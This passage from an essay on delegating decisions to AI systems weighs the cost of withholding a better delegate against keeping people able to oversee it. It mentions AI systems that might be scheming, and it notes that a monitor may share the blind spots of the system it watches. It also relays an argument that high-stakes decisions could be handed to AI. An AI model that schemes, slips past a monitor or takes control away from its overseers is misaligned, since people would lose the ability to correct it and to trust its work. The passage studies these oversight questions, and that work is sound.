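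Redwood Research describes a middle course in which people defer to AI systems on some tasks and keep control of others. If people eventually hand over everything, Redwood recommends choosing systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because these are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming. Those systems would then help make their successors trustworthy. But each successor is a much bigger change than an ordinary update, and if AI systems also decide when it is ready, people will be relying on the old system's record to trust a new one that has no record of its own.

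### The price of holding back

People lose b for every decision they keep from a better delegate. Suppose a diagnostic system would save two more lives per 1,000 patients and has treated 10,000 without causing a serious failure. If a hospital group waits for a trial elsewhere to reach 50,000 patients, it could lower its upper bound on the failure rate from 0.03% to 0.006%. But if the group would have used the system on 40,000 patients in the meantime, 80 people die whom the system would have saved. The delay is worthwhile only if the longer record has a reasonable chance of revealing something worse. The hospitals may not feel this loss, because nobody can name the 80 patients, whereas everyone would hear about a patient the system killed.

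The disadvantage of holding back also grows as the rest of the work speeds up. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reports that about 80% of the time in Claude's sessions is spent waiting for people. Removing the wait could make a session up to five times as fast, and a company that does so may overtake one that doesn't.

Forethought makes a broader case for eventually handing most high-stakes decisions to AI. It argues that, on several plausible views, a way of making decisions should be judged by how good the decisions are, not by whether people had a democratic say. If so, keeping people in charge could be a serious mistake when the stakes are enormous. But someone has to establish that the AI's decisions are better, and the largest decisions have the shortest records and the fewest checks. Because people can usually delegate later but can't reverse some handovers of control,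 they have good reason to wait before giving up the power to overrule an AI system. This is a much weaker reason to refuse its help with a diagnosis.

### Keeping people who can score the delegate

Delegation can also leave nobody able to judge the delegate when judging the work takes skill. Anyone can see where a hurricane came ashore, but it takes skill to tell whether a piece of safety research is sound or whether a doctor should have ordered another test. If AI systems do all such work, experts will get out of practice and beginners may never learn. Pistillo and colleagues quote OpenAI's warning that people might become unable to oversee "research processes they no longer understand".

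Other AI systems already do some of the scoring. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about one in 2,000 of them. But a monitor may have the same blind spots as the system it watches, and if people can't check the monitor either, the result is close to what Lipton calls self-certification.

The bank could preserve its clerks' skills by sending them a random 2% of payments to decide without help. It would give up 2% of its gain, but it could also use those payments to check whether the system was still better than the clerks. A hospital could hardly give 2% of its patients worse care, but it could ask doctors to record their own diagnosis in a random sample of cases before seeing the system's, and then use both to treat the patient. It could also mix a few scans with known diagnoses in with the real ones to measure each year how many of the system's likely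 mistakes its doctors could still catch.
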